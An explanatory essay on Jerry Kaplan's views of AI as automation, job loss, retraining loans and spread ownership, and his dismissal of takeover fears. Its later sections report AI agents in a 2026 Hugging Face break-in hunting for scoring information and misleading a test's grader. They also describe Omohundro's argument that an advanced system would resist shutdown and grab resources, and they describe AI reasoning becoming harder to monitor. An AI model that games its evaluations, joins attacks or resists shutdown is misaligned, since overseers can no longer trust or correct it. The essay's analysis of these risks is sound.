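# Jerry Kaplan on AI, jobs and wealth, and why he rejects fears of a robot takeover

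## Who Jerry Kaplan is and what he means by AI

Jerry Kaplan (born 1952) is an American computer scientist, entrepreneur and author who teaches the social and economic impact of artificial intelligence at Stanford University. He is not Jared Kaplan, the physicist who co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Since 2015 he has written three books on AI and regularly published articles and given talks. Throughout this work, he describes AI as the latest stage of automation, the long process by which machines take over tasks that people used to do. He expects this stage to take away many workers' livelihoods and make a small number of owners very rich. He doesn't expect the machines to seize control, and he has little patience with people who do. He called the public debate over AI's dangers "a real clown show" in an October 2026 interview with Claire Lehmann, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran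 Jerry Kaplan* (2026).

### Four companies and a classroom

The space race drew Kaplan to computers, according to Porchlight Books' review of *Humans Need Not Apply* (2015). He studied the history and philosophy of science at the University of Chicago, earned a doctorate in computer and information science at the University of Pennsylvania in 1979, and spent the next two years as a researcher at Stanford. Researchers there were working on expert systems, programs that encode a human specialist's knowledge as explicit rules and apply them to new cases. In 1981 Kaplan co-founded Teknowledge, which was one of the first companies to sell such programs to corporations and went public in 1986.

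His best-known venture, GO Corporation, did much worse. He started it in 1987, after a spell at the software company Lotus, to build a notebook-sized computer that people would write on with a pen. GO's operating system won an industry award, and IBM and AT&T put it in their machines, but hardly anyone bought them. GO spent $75 million of venture capital and closed in July 1994, months after AT&T had taken it over and sixteen years before Apple released the iPad. In *Startup* (1995), his book about GO, Kaplan concedes that the company never had meaningful sales.

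By then he had moved on to Onsale, an internet auction site he co-founded in 1994. It opened the following year, five months before eBay, and went public in 1997. In 2004 he started Winster, a social-games company, which he ran for eight years. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Jerry Kaplan*, his official Stanford biography, lists handheld tablets and online auctions among his inventions. That overstates his role, though he was certainly early to both.

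Kaplan is now an adjunct lecturer at Stanford in computer science and in international policy. His course, listed at Stanford Law School as *The Social & Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, requires no programming. According to the catalog, it explains jargon such as "hallucination" and "jailbreaking". The syllabus includes the question of whether there is currently an AI bubble.

Kaplan's first book on AI, *Humans Need Not Apply* (2015), is about who gains and who loses when machines can do most kinds of work, and what governments might do about it. The announcement for his talk on the book at Microsoft Research described the prospect of "a new age of affluence and leisure", but warned that getting there could be "protracted and brutal" unless society dealt with unstable job markets and unequal incomes. John Gilbey, who reviewed the book for Times Higher Education, thought it was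 in some ways written by a Silicon Valley insider for other insiders. Kaplan counts himself among the small elite who benefit from the inequality he describes, as the Star Tribune's review notes.

The other two books are primers. *Artificial Intelligence: What Everyone Needs to Know* (2016) explains the field to general readers and covers its legal and ethical questions. *Generative Artificial Intelligence: What Everyone Needs to Know* (2024) uses a question-and-answer format to do the same for the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text or images on request. Kaplan used one of these systems to copy-edit the book and write the short summary that opens each chapter. A Kirkus Reviews critic admired the book's account of the technology but thought the philosophy was the weakest part, noting that Kaplan sends readers to Wikipedia on free will. He has also written opinion pieces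 for the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and other publications.

### The same tasks by other means

Kaplan starts from the idea that a machine can do a person's task without doing it the way a person does. People need intelligence to play chess or translate a letter. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, he writes that a computer doing the same thing merely shows that "there are other ways to solve these problems." The translation programs he had in mind relied on statistical correlations across huge collections of texts paired with their translations, and much less on any advance in understanding language.

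Kaplan's favorite illustration is the calculator, which he discusses at most length in the Carnegie Council's *Humans Need Not Apply* (2016), the transcript of a talk he gave at the New York institute. "Calculator" was once a job title, though historians more often call these workers "computers". They were usually women who did sums by hand, and Kaplan describes the job as skilled and well paid, requiring training and close attention to detail. Shortly before and during the Second World War, engineers built machines that could do the same sums faster and with fewer mistakes. Kaplan says people at the time thought these machines were intelligent. Nobody in his 2016 audience thought a computer was intelligent because it could add up a column of numbers, or feared that adding machines would rise up. Devices that do the same work are now so cheap that companies give them away at trade shows.

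The machines were as capable as before, but people had got used to them and had come to see arithmetic as something a mechanism can do. Kaplan thinks the public is now making the same mistake with programs that recognize faces or drive cars, and that these too will stop seeming intelligent. He expects the same even of programs that make art. A program given enough Renaissance paintings can learn to sort new pictures by style, and running it in reverse produces pictures that look like Renaissance paintings. Kaplan calls this a mathematical technique, though listeners call it creative.

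He also gives older examples. Weavers trained for years before the Jacquard loom, which used punched cards to set the pattern, arrived in the early 1800s. He imagines them concluding that such machines would soon be able to do anything. In the magazine piece, he adds coffee tasters, sheet metal workers and the many artists who animated Cinderella's hair, a job that computer graphics did for Rapunzel's.

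Kaplan means all this to change what people worry about. At the Carnegie Council, he complained that anyone who gets their idea of AI from the *Terminator* films will want to lock the doors and keep the robots out. Someone who sees AI as automation will think of the weavers who lost their work and the mill owners who got rich, and will ask who will lose and who will gain this time. Kaplan's interest in jobs and ownership comes from this second view. He wants to deal with these issues quickly because he expects this transition to take a couple of decades, whereas the Industrial Revolution took two centuries.

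### Synthetic intellects and forged laborers

Kaplan says that learning from data lets the newest machines automate work that looms and adding machines could not do. For decades most AI researchers followed John McCarthy, a founder of the field, in trying to reproduce human reasoning with mathematical logic. Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell wanted to simulate the way brain cells interact instead. His "neural networks" were out of fashion for a long time but are now the leading form of machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in a large body of examples without a programmer having to write out the rules. In the Carnegie Council's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the transcript of a second talk there, Kaplan attributes the comeback more to circumstances than to scientific breakthroughs. Computers had become about a million times more powerful, and a great deal of training data was finally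 available in electronic form.

*Humans Need Not Apply* names the two kinds of machine that result. A synthetic intellect is software that learns from data and does work that people do with their minds. One example is an automatic trading program, which finds patterns in market data and buys or sells based on them. A forged laborer is a system of sensors and moving parts, guided by software, that does physical work. A self-driving car, which Kaplan brings up in nearly every talk, fits this description because its sensors feed software that controls the steering and brakes.

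The two kinds overlap because a forged laborer usually needs a synthetic intellect to direct it. According to getAbstract's summary of the book, the combined systems can be too complicated for even their makers to understand fully. The summary also mentions trading programs' role in the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

Both of Kaplan's terms make the machines sound rather like people, yet within months of publishing the terms he was complaining that others did the same.

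### The trouble with the name

McCarthy was a junior professor at Dartmouth College when he coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a workshop there in the summer of 1956. According to Kaplan, who later knew him at Stanford, McCarthy made up a new name because he didn't want people to mistake the workshop for another conference on cybernetics, the study of control systems, for which Norbert Wiener of MIT was world-famous. Kaplan calls the name "one of the great marketing coups of all time", though an accidental one, and remembers McCarthy as having few social graces. At the Carnegie Council in December 2016, Kaplan said nobody would be worried about the field if McCarthy had called it "logical programming" or "symbolic systems".

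Kaplan argues that the word "intelligence" leads people to expect a mind. Because they know artificial minds only from films, they assume the machine will have moods, resentments and eventually plans of its own. He calls this "a false anthropomorphism for what is basically an engineering discipline". The later terms "machine learning" and "neural networks" mislead non-specialists in the same way, by suggesting a student and a brain, though specialists use them harmlessly to refer to particular techniques.

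Kaplan blames companies as well as McCarthy, because they show off their programs with natural-sounding voices, facial expressions and simulated feelings. IBM's Watson appeared pleased when it won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which made good television but didn't show viewers anything true about the program. Kaplan doesn't mind a humanlike manner that makes a computer easier to use, but he objects to using it to fool people. He once described a cute robot he could build for Times Square that would hold out a little cup and plead for a dollar. It would collect money all day because passers-by would feel sorry for what was really a vending machine.

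By 2017 Kaplan thought the name "artificial intelligence" was distorting policy. In *AI's PR Problem* (2017), written for MIT Technology Review, he pointed to a European Parliament committee that wanted intelligent robots to be registered, partly so that officials could assess their ethical character. He also cited the campaign against autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without a further human decision), which was influencing the United Nations and the Pentagon. He suggested that with a less "spooky" name, the field might have seemed as prosaic as operations research. His proposed alternative was "anthropic computing", which would cover computer systems modeled on biology, machines that mimic human form or abilities, and programs that deal with people in familiar ways. "Anthropic" here means "relating to human beings", not the company, which was founded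 later.

This name is an odd way to discourage anthropomorphism, since it still refers to humans and drops only the reference to intelligence. It didn't catch on, and Kaplan's next book had "artificial intelligence" on the cover.

### Generative AI and the memory of an earlier bust

Kaplan's opinion of what machines can do has changed a good deal since those talks. In 2016 he thought it a mistake to call a machine "creative" at all, and his example of a useful assistant was Apple's Siri, which could set an alarm but failed at nearly anything more abstract. The chatbots impressed him. In Publishers Weekly's *Generative AI Will Save Us, Not Destroy Us* (2024), he said that most earlier systems had one specific task, such as recognizing cats, while the new ones were "much more general" and the same program could draft a college essay, explain how to change a tire and diagnose an illness. He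 went further in *This is gonna change everything*, an interview for the magazine of the Chinese technology company Huawei, where he called the systems "in a way, generally intelligent" and even, "for lack of a better word, creative". He said generative AI might turn out to be the most important invention in human history.

Kaplan still saw AI as automation in July 2026, when he published *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* in the online magazine Persuasion. The essay places chatbots in the history of programming languages. The first programmers he knew wrote sequences of simple commands in assembly language. They dismissed Fortran, which let people write more as they think, as "not real programming." Each later language hid more of the machinery, until a single command could set off thousands of operations. Kaplan sees typing a request to a chatbot as the final step in this process.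 It is programming in plain English, and a person can do it well or badly. When he tells his Tesla to take him to the grocery store, the car's software works out that he means the local Safeway.

Kaplan wrote in the 2010s that "there is no 'they'" behind the machines, and he repeated the claim in nearly the same words in 2024 and 2026. His case against superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, relies heavily on this claim.

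Kaplan is much less optimistic about AI investment, having worked in the industry during an earlier boom. A history column in Communications of the ACM recounts how enthusiasm for expert systems and a flood of public funding in the 1980s moved AI from the laboratory into many startups, including Teknowledge. A companion column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, attributes the "AI winter", the slump of the late 1980s, to the collapse of that bubble. Kaplan's own explanation, in the Computer History Museum's *Is Today's AI Boom Different?* (2025), is that expert systems weren't good enough to do what their sellers had promised, and that Teknowledge had built its business on wrong assumptions. He believes that today's AI companies are making wrong assumptions of their own. In October 2025 he told the museum's audience that the current boom is "different just like last time", and predicted that the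 bubble would burst with dire consequences for the whole of society. In the Persuasion essay he calls it "a sure bet" that many of the data centers now being built will be used for something else once the "AI mania" fades.

Kaplan nevertheless told Huawei's interviewer that AI was not over-hyped. He compared it to the internet, which also had its period "when everybody was throwing money at it" and still went on to change most of the economy. A technology can be as important as its promoters believe and still lose its early investors a lot of money. At the museum, he and Adam Cheyer, a co-founder of Siri, agreed that timing determines whether an innovation succeeds. Kaplan had learned this at GO, which spent its backers' money on a tablet computer in the early 1990s, too early for it to succeed.

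## Jobs, retraining loans and who owns the machines

Kaplan thinks AI will leave many people unqualified for the available jobs, while the owners of the machines keep most of the gains. He doesn't think it will cause a shortage of jobs. He set out his reasoning most fully in Communications of the ACM, starting from the observation that machines automate tasks rather than whole jobs. A worker who follows well-defined procedures toward a clear-cut goal may lose her job to a machine. If the machine can do only some of her tasks, it may make her more productive instead. Either way, the work costs less and society gets richer. People spend the extra money on things they couldn't afford before, and businesses hire workers to supply them.

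Kaplan's standard example is farming. Two hundred years ago, he writes, more than 90 percent of American workers farmed. Today barely 2 percent do, and they grow far more food. (His book puts the figures at 80 percent and 1.5 percent, according to Porchlight's review.) Yet more Americans have jobs than ever. In January 2016 Kaplan told a Carnegie Council audience that people from 1800 wouldn't have recognized their jobs as work. They would have advised him to work two hours a day, build a shack with an outhouse and buy a jug of wine. People kept working full days because they came to want more than that.

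But the move off the farms took two centuries. If it had taken 20 years, Kaplan said, there would have been plenty of food and nobody with the money to buy it. He expects AI to move at roughly that faster pace and so to cause structural unemployment, in which workers' skills don't fit the available jobs.

The profits go to whoever can afford the machines. Kaplan called American income inequality "a national disgrace" in the same talk, and in a question-and-answer session on Product Hunt, a website for new products, he described the conflict as between rich people who can invest in automation and "the rest of us (workers)". The book contrasts Jeff Bezos of Amazon with a man who once worked for Kaplan. The man was an immigrant's son who had worked his way to a business degree, but the only jobs he could get were as a trainee manager at a car-rental company or as a cable installer, as his father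 had been.

### Checking the numbers and the forecasts

Kaplan's optimism about jobs depends on continued growth. At his second Carnegie Council talk, in December 2016, he said that average American household income was $1,000 in 1800, in today's dollars, and had doubled every 40 years since, to about $50,000. That is growth of about 1.75 percent a year. At that rate, income would have doubled 5.4 times between 1800 and 2016, reaching roughly $42,000. This is close enough to his $50,000 for a talk, though it shows only that his figures are consistent with each other.

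Kaplan is less consistent about what doubles: sometimes household income, sometimes household wealth, and sometimes the whole economy. The economy must have grown much faster than the average household's income or wealth, because there are so many more households. Averages also hide the problem he worries about, since they rise even if all the new money goes to a few people. Karel Baloun complained in a Goodreads review of the book that Kaplan used averages where medians would have shown much more inequality.

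His forecasts about particular jobs have been less accurate. In December 2016 he said that radiology "soon will be obsolete". Ten years later hospitals still employ radiologists, many of whom now use AI to help them read scans. Kaplan could have avoided this mistake by following his own rule about tasks. A program can learn from examples to find a tumor in an image, because that task has a clear-cut goal. But a radiologist also decides which scan a patient needs, discusses the result with other doctors and performs biopsies. According to Baloun, the book also predicted that driving jobs would disappear rapidly. In 2026 people still drive nearly all of America's trucks and buses.

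AI has caused only small job losses across the whole economy so far. In April 2026, Lichtenberg reported in the Fortune article *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree* that Goldman Sachs researchers estimated AI was eliminating about 16,000 American jobs a month. That's about 190,000 a year, or roughly one in 800 of the country's 160 million or so jobs. This is far slower than the 20-year collapse of farm work that Kaplan asked his audience to imagine, though the rate measured in early 2026 may not hold for long because AI is improving so fast.

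The same researchers found that the losses fell disproportionately on younger workers. This doesn't fit Kaplan's account very well, because he worries about people whose skills are out of date, and young people have the most recent training. If AI is taking over the simpler tasks that employers used to give beginners, a new qualification won't help much, because graduates still need an employer to give them a first job.

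### Who will do the new jobs?

Sondra Stein, an audience member at both Carnegie Council talks, asked Kaplan each time whether there would be enough jobs for everyone. Both times he answered that, historically, every transition had created new kinds of work. He said he couldn't name the professions of 2036 but was confident they would exist. Two of his daughters had just started in jobs that hadn't existed when they entered high school, one at a company selling online courses and the other promoting restaurants on social media. He also suggested competitive gaming, Bitcoin mining, growing prize orchids and playing in symphony orchestras. At the first talk, Stein replied that she didn't know "that we can always extrapolate from the past."

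I think the history is a weaker guide than Kaplan makes it sound.

She had a point. Farm workers could move into factories and offices because tractors couldn't do the work there. New wealth leads people to want new things, but it creates jobs only if people can supply those things most cheaply or if buyers insist on a human being. An AI system that can learn the new work as quickly as a displaced worker breaks the link between wealth and jobs. His daughter's new profession was writing social media posts for restaurants, which a chatbot now does on request. Specialized computers were already doing the Bitcoin mining in 2016.

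Kaplan's answer to this in 2016 was that AI programs were narrow. He told the December audience that engineers were not building "ever more general technologies" that would rival people and take their jobs. By 2024, because of chatbots, he had come to believe that some programs were general. He hasn't withdrawn the argument from history, but he has given up one of the main reasons for believing it applies to AI.

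Economists also argue from comparative advantage that even if machines were better at everything, their capacity would be limited, so people would still find work wherever machines were least worth using. That may be right, but the wages could be very low.

Kaplan favors work in which customers want a person. He thinks the safest jobs involve varied activities, new problems in chaotic surroundings, or the honest expression of feeling. A cash machine is as good as a bank teller for withdrawing money, but no one wants a robot priest to hear their confession or a mechanical undertaker to console them. He imagines a society of well-paid artisans, performers, caregivers, personal shoppers and advisors. He also told Product Hunt users that selling and persuasion were among the surprising things machines could automate, which could threaten the personal shoppers' jobs.

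Kaplan takes a much darker view in the book's passage on Karl Marx, quoted in Porchlight's review, where he warns that rich people will hardly need to employ anyone. Yet according to Baloun, he also argues that the richest 5 percent could employ two thirds of Americans out of their investment income alone. Both can be true if the rich no longer need workers but still want them, just as people pay to hear a live orchestra. That desire is a fragile basis for most people's livelihoods, and Baloun expects customers to prefer the robots.

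### The job mortgage

Kaplan proposes that workers whose skills are no longer in demand retrain with a job mortgage, a loan secured only by the borrower's future earnings. He objects that the American government will lend students money to learn almost anything, whether or not employers want it. Graduates who can't find work still owe the money, and bankruptcy rarely frees them. He told the Carnegie Council that a homeowner who can't pay can give up the house and walk away, although this is true only in some states. He wants training loans to work the same way. Private lenders would make the loans and collect a share of the borrower's later income, with no claim on her other assets. Since they would lose money on useless courses, they would probably finance nurses, whom hospitals badly needed, and turn down law students.

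Kaplan credits the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, among others. *A Solution to the Student Loan Crisis*, an article in a law journal, describes Friedman's version as a "human capital contract", in which an investor pays for a student's education in exchange for a percentage of her later earnings. This is more like buying shares in a person than lending to her, because a student who gets rich pays back far more than one who doesn't.

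In his book, Kaplan gives employers a role in the loans that he didn't mention in his talk. According to the Economist's review, a company would agree to hire the worker after her training and get a tax break in return. Kemal Derviş, a former Turkish economy minister, describes a looser commitment in Brookings' *Humanizing an inhuman future*, in which the company sponsors the worker and offers the prospect of a job. Her repayments begin when the job does and can't exceed a set percentage of her income. If there is no job, she owes only a fraction of the loan and the company covers the rest.

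In an example with invented numbers, a warehouse worker borrows $30,000 at 6 percent interest over ten years to train as a technician. For simplicity, interest starts when she finishes the course. Under the job mortgage, her payments can't exceed 10 percent of her income, and she owes only a quarter of the loan if the company doesn't hire her. With an ordinary student loan, her payments would be fixed.

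| What happens after the course | Ordinary student loan | Job mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| The company hires her at $50,000 a year | $333 a month for ten years | $333 a month for ten years |
| The company doesn't hire her, and she earns $24,000 elsewhere | $333 a month for ten years | $83 a month for ten years; the company covers $22,500 of the loan |
| The company hires her, software replaces her after three years, and she then earns $24,000 | $333 a month for seven more years | $200 a month for about fourteen more years |

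The job mortgage makes the biggest difference to the borrower when the job never appears, because an ordinary loan would then take a sixth of her pay. The mortgage also gives the company a reason to be honest about how many technicians it needs, since a bad guess costs it $22,500.

The retraining loan scheme does much less for a worker whose new skill is also automated. The company has already met its obligation by hiring her. The cap lowers her monthly payments but doubles her repayment period, unless the contract cancels the debt after a certain number of years. This second loss of a skill to automation is the most important case if AI keeps improving, but neither Derviş nor the Economist's reviewer mentions any protection against it. Employers can't easily provide that protection either, because they would have to predict which skills AI will lack several years from now.

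Upstart, an American company, tried something close to Friedman's version. In a 2013 discussion on Econlib, an economics website, the company said it checked each person's reported income against their tax returns every year. A reader who had read the terms reported that people could buy their way out for five times the original sum, so someone who had received $20,000 might have to pay $100,000. If they failed to pay, Upstart could convert the original sum into a loan at 15 percent interest. These terms show how hard it is to lend against future earnings alone, since people who expect to earn a lot have good reason to borrow elsewhere and the investor needs some way to collect from people who won't pay. Upstart later turned to ordinary personal loans.

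The job mortgage has not impressed many of the book's readers. Baloun called it regressive and "just a tweak on painful student loans". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who also reviewed the book on Goodreads, wrote that he didn't have enough background to follow the chapter. Derviş thought the proposal useful but far too small for the changes Kaplan predicted. This seems right, because a training loan can help a worker change occupations but can't create jobs in the new one.

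### Spreading the ownership

Kaplan's other main proposal would help even people who never find another job. He reasons that if most income will come from owning machines, more people should own them. He would have the government certify a "public benefit index" for each company, which would measure how widely its ownership is spread. Companies that score well would pay less corporate tax. Craig Quiter, another reviewer on Goodreads, says the index depends on the number of shareholders.

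A lower tax rate would encourage companies to seek more shareholders, but people would still need money to buy shares. Kaplan proposes using Social Security, the national pension system. According to the Economist's review, the government would let people choose which companies it invested some of their Social Security funds in. A cleaner with no savings could then own part of a company whose robots clean offices.

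The idea has some academic support. *Unequal Ownership* (2025), a law and economics article, argues for spreading share ownership to middle- and low-income households so that more people benefit when companies with little competition earn excess profits. AI may well produce such companies.

Counting shareholders wouldn't be enough for Kaplan's index, because a company could give one share each to a million people and leave the founder with almost everything. William Mundell, a businessman who has proposed a similar index for employee ownership, wants a "company Gini coefficient", named after the standard measure of inequality, that would reflect how much each person owns. He points out that even publicly traded companies don't report enough about employee ownership for anyone to calculate it. Kaplan's index would need much more disclosure than the law now requires.

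A tax break also has no effect on a company that pays no tax. Technology companies often lose money for years while they try to dominate a market, as the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz note in *Sharing the Algorithm*. By the time such a company has profits to tax, its early investors have made their fortunes. Quiter writes that the tax break is for public companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic grew enormous while still private.

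Kaplan accepts that his plan would work slowly. He told the Carnegie Council that the country didn't need to "steal from the rich", because in 40 years there would be twice as much money and the question was who would get the new half. This makes the proposal easier for the rich to accept, but it is less reassuring for people who lose their jobs in the meantime, since he expects most of the disruption within two decades.

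For those people he supports either a guaranteed basic income, which everyone receives, or a negative income tax, which tops up low earnings and shrinks as they rise. He said that "study after study" had shown that a basic income makes people more willing to take risks and start businesses, but he didn't name any. He compared it to the Homestead Acts, which gave land to settlers who agreed to work it. Land was then most of the country's wealth, and Kaplan thinks the modern equivalent is to give people financial assets. The comparison fits his ownership plan better than it fits a basic income, because settlers got an asset they had to farm for years before it was theirs, while a basic income is a regular payment with no conditions. The Homestead Acts also relied on taking from others, since much of the land had belonged to Native Americans.

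In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much faster way to spread ownership. Companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time 50 percent tax in stock, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Slashdot's *Bernie Sanders Unveils $7 Trillion Plan To Give Americans Control of AI*. The stock would go into a public fund that Sanders estimates would be worth about $7 trillion. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, partly in direct payments to Americans, as Avi-Yonah explains in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* (2026). That's $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for every person in the country if all of it went to direct payments, which would help but wouldn't be enough to live on.

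Sanders's plan draws on the work of Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who argue that a tax paid in shares can be collected from companies that have no profits yet and gives the public a voice in how they are run. They expect the owners to sue, arguing that the government is taking their property without compensation, and they acknowledge that public ownership could invite corruption. Kaplan's index avoids both problems because it is voluntary and leaves the shares with individuals. Sanders's fund would hold stock in AI companies, and Kaplan has been predicting since at least 2025 that the AI bubble will burst. If he's right, the fund could lose much of its value soon after the public acquired it. Kaplan's plan would spread people's money across whichever companies they chose, though in a boom many people would probably choose AI companies.

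## Why Kaplan says AI will not take over

Kaplan says there is no "they", meaning that machines have no minds and so no ambitions. In his 2017 piece for MIT Technology Review, he wrote that the owner of a car that drives her to the office needn't worry that it will sign up with Uber to earn gas money during her meeting, unless she tells it to. He put fears of an AI takeover, meaning lasting control over humanity against its will, in the same class as fears of zombies. In December 2016 he told the Carnegie Council that aliens were a more sensible worry than superintelligence, because aliens could at least land at any minute.

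Michael Kaufman, an audience member, said Kaplan had dismissed Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk for not being experts without explaining why they were wrong. Kaufman asked for three or four reasons, but Kaplan mostly gave one.

### A kitchen full of gadgets

Kaplan's reason was that AI's famous victories were largely unrelated. An IBM program beat the world chess champion in 1997, IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and a Google program beat a leading Go player in 2016. Kaplan thought engineers had used different tools for each, though outsiders saw a single machine intelligence getting steadily smarter. He said someone who can't see into a kitchen might imagine an incredible mechanical chef, when the kitchen really holds many separate gadgets. In an article the following March, he added that Google's Go program was not a refined version of IBM's chess program. He compared the search for general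 intelligence to the medieval search for a way to turn lead into gold.

This was a fair description of AI in 2016, but it doesn't describe the general-purpose models of 2026. In July 2026, copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR, which tests AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research then investigated, using the same model to comb through the records. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Nobody had to build a new tool for the investigation, because the same model could do both jobs.

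Kaplan qualified his view, telling Kaufman that people might eventually "come up with something", but that it would have to be very different from the methods of the day. Six months later, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Kaplan could claim he was right because the transformer was new, but it is still a neural network that finds patterns in an enormous collection of examples, which is how he had described machine learning earlier that evening.

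Kaplan has also changed his account of AI's wins at chess, Go and *Jeopardy!*. In 2016 he argued that the winning programs had too little in common to show progress. In a July 2026 essay for Persuasion, he says they won mainly because they could explore possibilities quickly and systematically. He plays down the thousands of software flaws reportedly found by Mythos, a model from Anthropic, by saying it probably just did the same. On this account, the earlier programs share a strength that Mythos has more of.

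### Does the danger depend on measuring intelligence?

Kaplan's essay responds to *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), which Persuasion had published a month earlier. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns to keep people in control of AI. Kaplan argues that the fear of superintelligence depends on three false premises: that intelligence is a measurable quantity, that machines can improve themselves without limit, and that they will develop goals of their own.

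Kaplan argues that intelligence is a subjective judgment, like beauty or virtue. He relies on the psychologist Howard Gardner, whose 1983 book *Frames of Mind* divided intelligence into separate kinds, such as linguistic, musical and interpersonal. If there is no single scale, it makes little sense to say that a machine has surpassed us. Kaplan adds that test scores can mislead. A program may pass the bar exam, which largely tests memory of the law, and still be unfit to practice, since lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

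Many psychologists reject Gardner's theory because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But even if Gardner is right, Miotti's argument still works, because he defines superintelligent systems by their ability to act on their own, far outperform people and overpower a country's security forces. A machine that could out-plan, out-hack and out-persuade its opponents would be dangerous even if it lacked musical intelligence. One reader made much the same point in a comment under the essay, asking what the definition of intelligence had to do with anything. The reader also complained that Kaplan "doesn't engage with basic argumentation in the field".

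Kaplan is right that machine ability is uneven. Wijk and colleagues found that their AI analysts had much worse judgment than human researchers. One overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. Yet the same model was good enough to help break into a technology company. An AI system can still be dangerous when its uneven ability makes it hard to rank against a person.

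### How far can self-improvement go?

In recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI systems helps build a better one. Kaplan thinks this is "entirely feasible" but can't continue without limit, because nearly every process reaches a point where no more improvement is possible. His example is a web browser that takes ten seconds to fetch a page. He could rewrite it to take one second, then a tenth of a second, but he could never make it fetch the page before the user asks for it.

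This proves that a limit exists, which few people would deny, but not where it is. His browser gets a hundred times faster before it comes anywhere near the barrier, and a machine a hundred times better than people at planning or programming would be enough to worry about. There's also no obvious reason why the limit should be near human ability. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that nerve signals travel at 120 meters per second at most, while computer components can exchange signals at the speed of light.

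Go, one of Kaplan's own examples, shows how high a limit can be. In 2017 Google DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the Korean champion. Its progress eventually slowed, as Kaplan would expect, but by then no human player could compete with it. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of practice games entirely on a computer. Much of AI research is slower, because experiments take time and scarce computing power.

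Recent measurements show no sign of a limit yet. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. On METR's largely software tasks, this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

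That is fast, but the improvement comes from human researchers and bigger computers as well as from AI. Anthropic tried to separate AI's contribution in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

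The exact share of the work that AI does matters. If AI did 26 percent of research work instantly and people took as long as ever over the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. A runaway would therefore speed up research only modestly until quite late. The figures for 2026 don't show that one has started, but they give Kaplan little support for ruling it out.

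### Goals that nobody assigned

Kaplan's main argument is that machines have no goals except the ones people give them. He writes that a superintelligent AI would just "sit there waiting for some input from us". If a self-improving system did something else, he would call it a "bug", a failure to carry out its user's intentions, which he considers quite different from a machine pursuing its own goals.

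The usual reply accepts that people supply the original goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot whose only given goal is to win at chess. It can't win if someone unplugs it, and extra computing power would help it play better. Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, a sufficiently advanced robot of this kind would resist being turned off, break into other machines and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. It would do these things to win, and it wouldn't need feelings or consciousness.

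Kaplan's car is an equally good example. If its owner tells it to keep the tank full without spending her money, signing up with Uber during her meeting becomes a sensible plan, even though she never told it to.

Ordinary chess programs have never behaved like Omohundro's robot, because they consider only moves on the board. Omohundro's argument applies to systems that know a lot about the world and can choose among many kinds of action. Kaplan's critics were already using this argument when his first book on AI came out. *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (Muehlhauser, 2015) lists answers to several other skeptics under the label "convergent instrumental goals", meaning subgoals useful for almost any purpose. Kaplan's essay does not mention the idea.

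Kaplan blames bad design for the killings by HAL 9000, the spaceship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In the film, HAL wrongly predicts that a part will fail. Two of the astronauts decide to switch HAL off, and it kills most of the crew to protect the mission. Kaplan wrote in Communications of the ACM that HAL's designers "failed to prioritize its goals properly". At the Carnegie Council, he called the film's premise laughable and asked how hard it could be for an engineer to build in the rule that killing people is a bad idea.

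Researchers who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, would accept most of this diagnosis. HAL has a mission that someone gave it, and it can't complete the mission if it's switched off. But these researchers disagree with Kaplan about how hard the problem is to fix. He pictures an engineer adding a missing rule to a program. Miotti points out that engineers now grow AI systems from huge amounts of data and don't understand most of what goes on inside them, so there may be no obvious place to put the rule. Kaplan says users can read a chatbot's deliberations by clicking on the word "thinking", but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning.

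### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026, and Kaplan's essay came out the next day. He presented the incident as further proof that there is no "they". He wrote that OpenAI had switched off its safeguards and told the program to attack things. Once free, by his account, the program finished its task and "dutifully reported its results" rather than "fly like a bird and live large".

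The investigation published in August supports part of this. OpenAI had turned off filters that would probably have blocked much of the attack. The AI agents, systems that take a series of actions toward a task with little human direction, were taking a hacking test, and many did not know that their tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way. Wijk and colleagues analyzed 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour and found that 97 were looking for information about how the test was scored, in order to get a passing grade. The agents also did a great deal to mislead the scoring system, but very little to deceive people.

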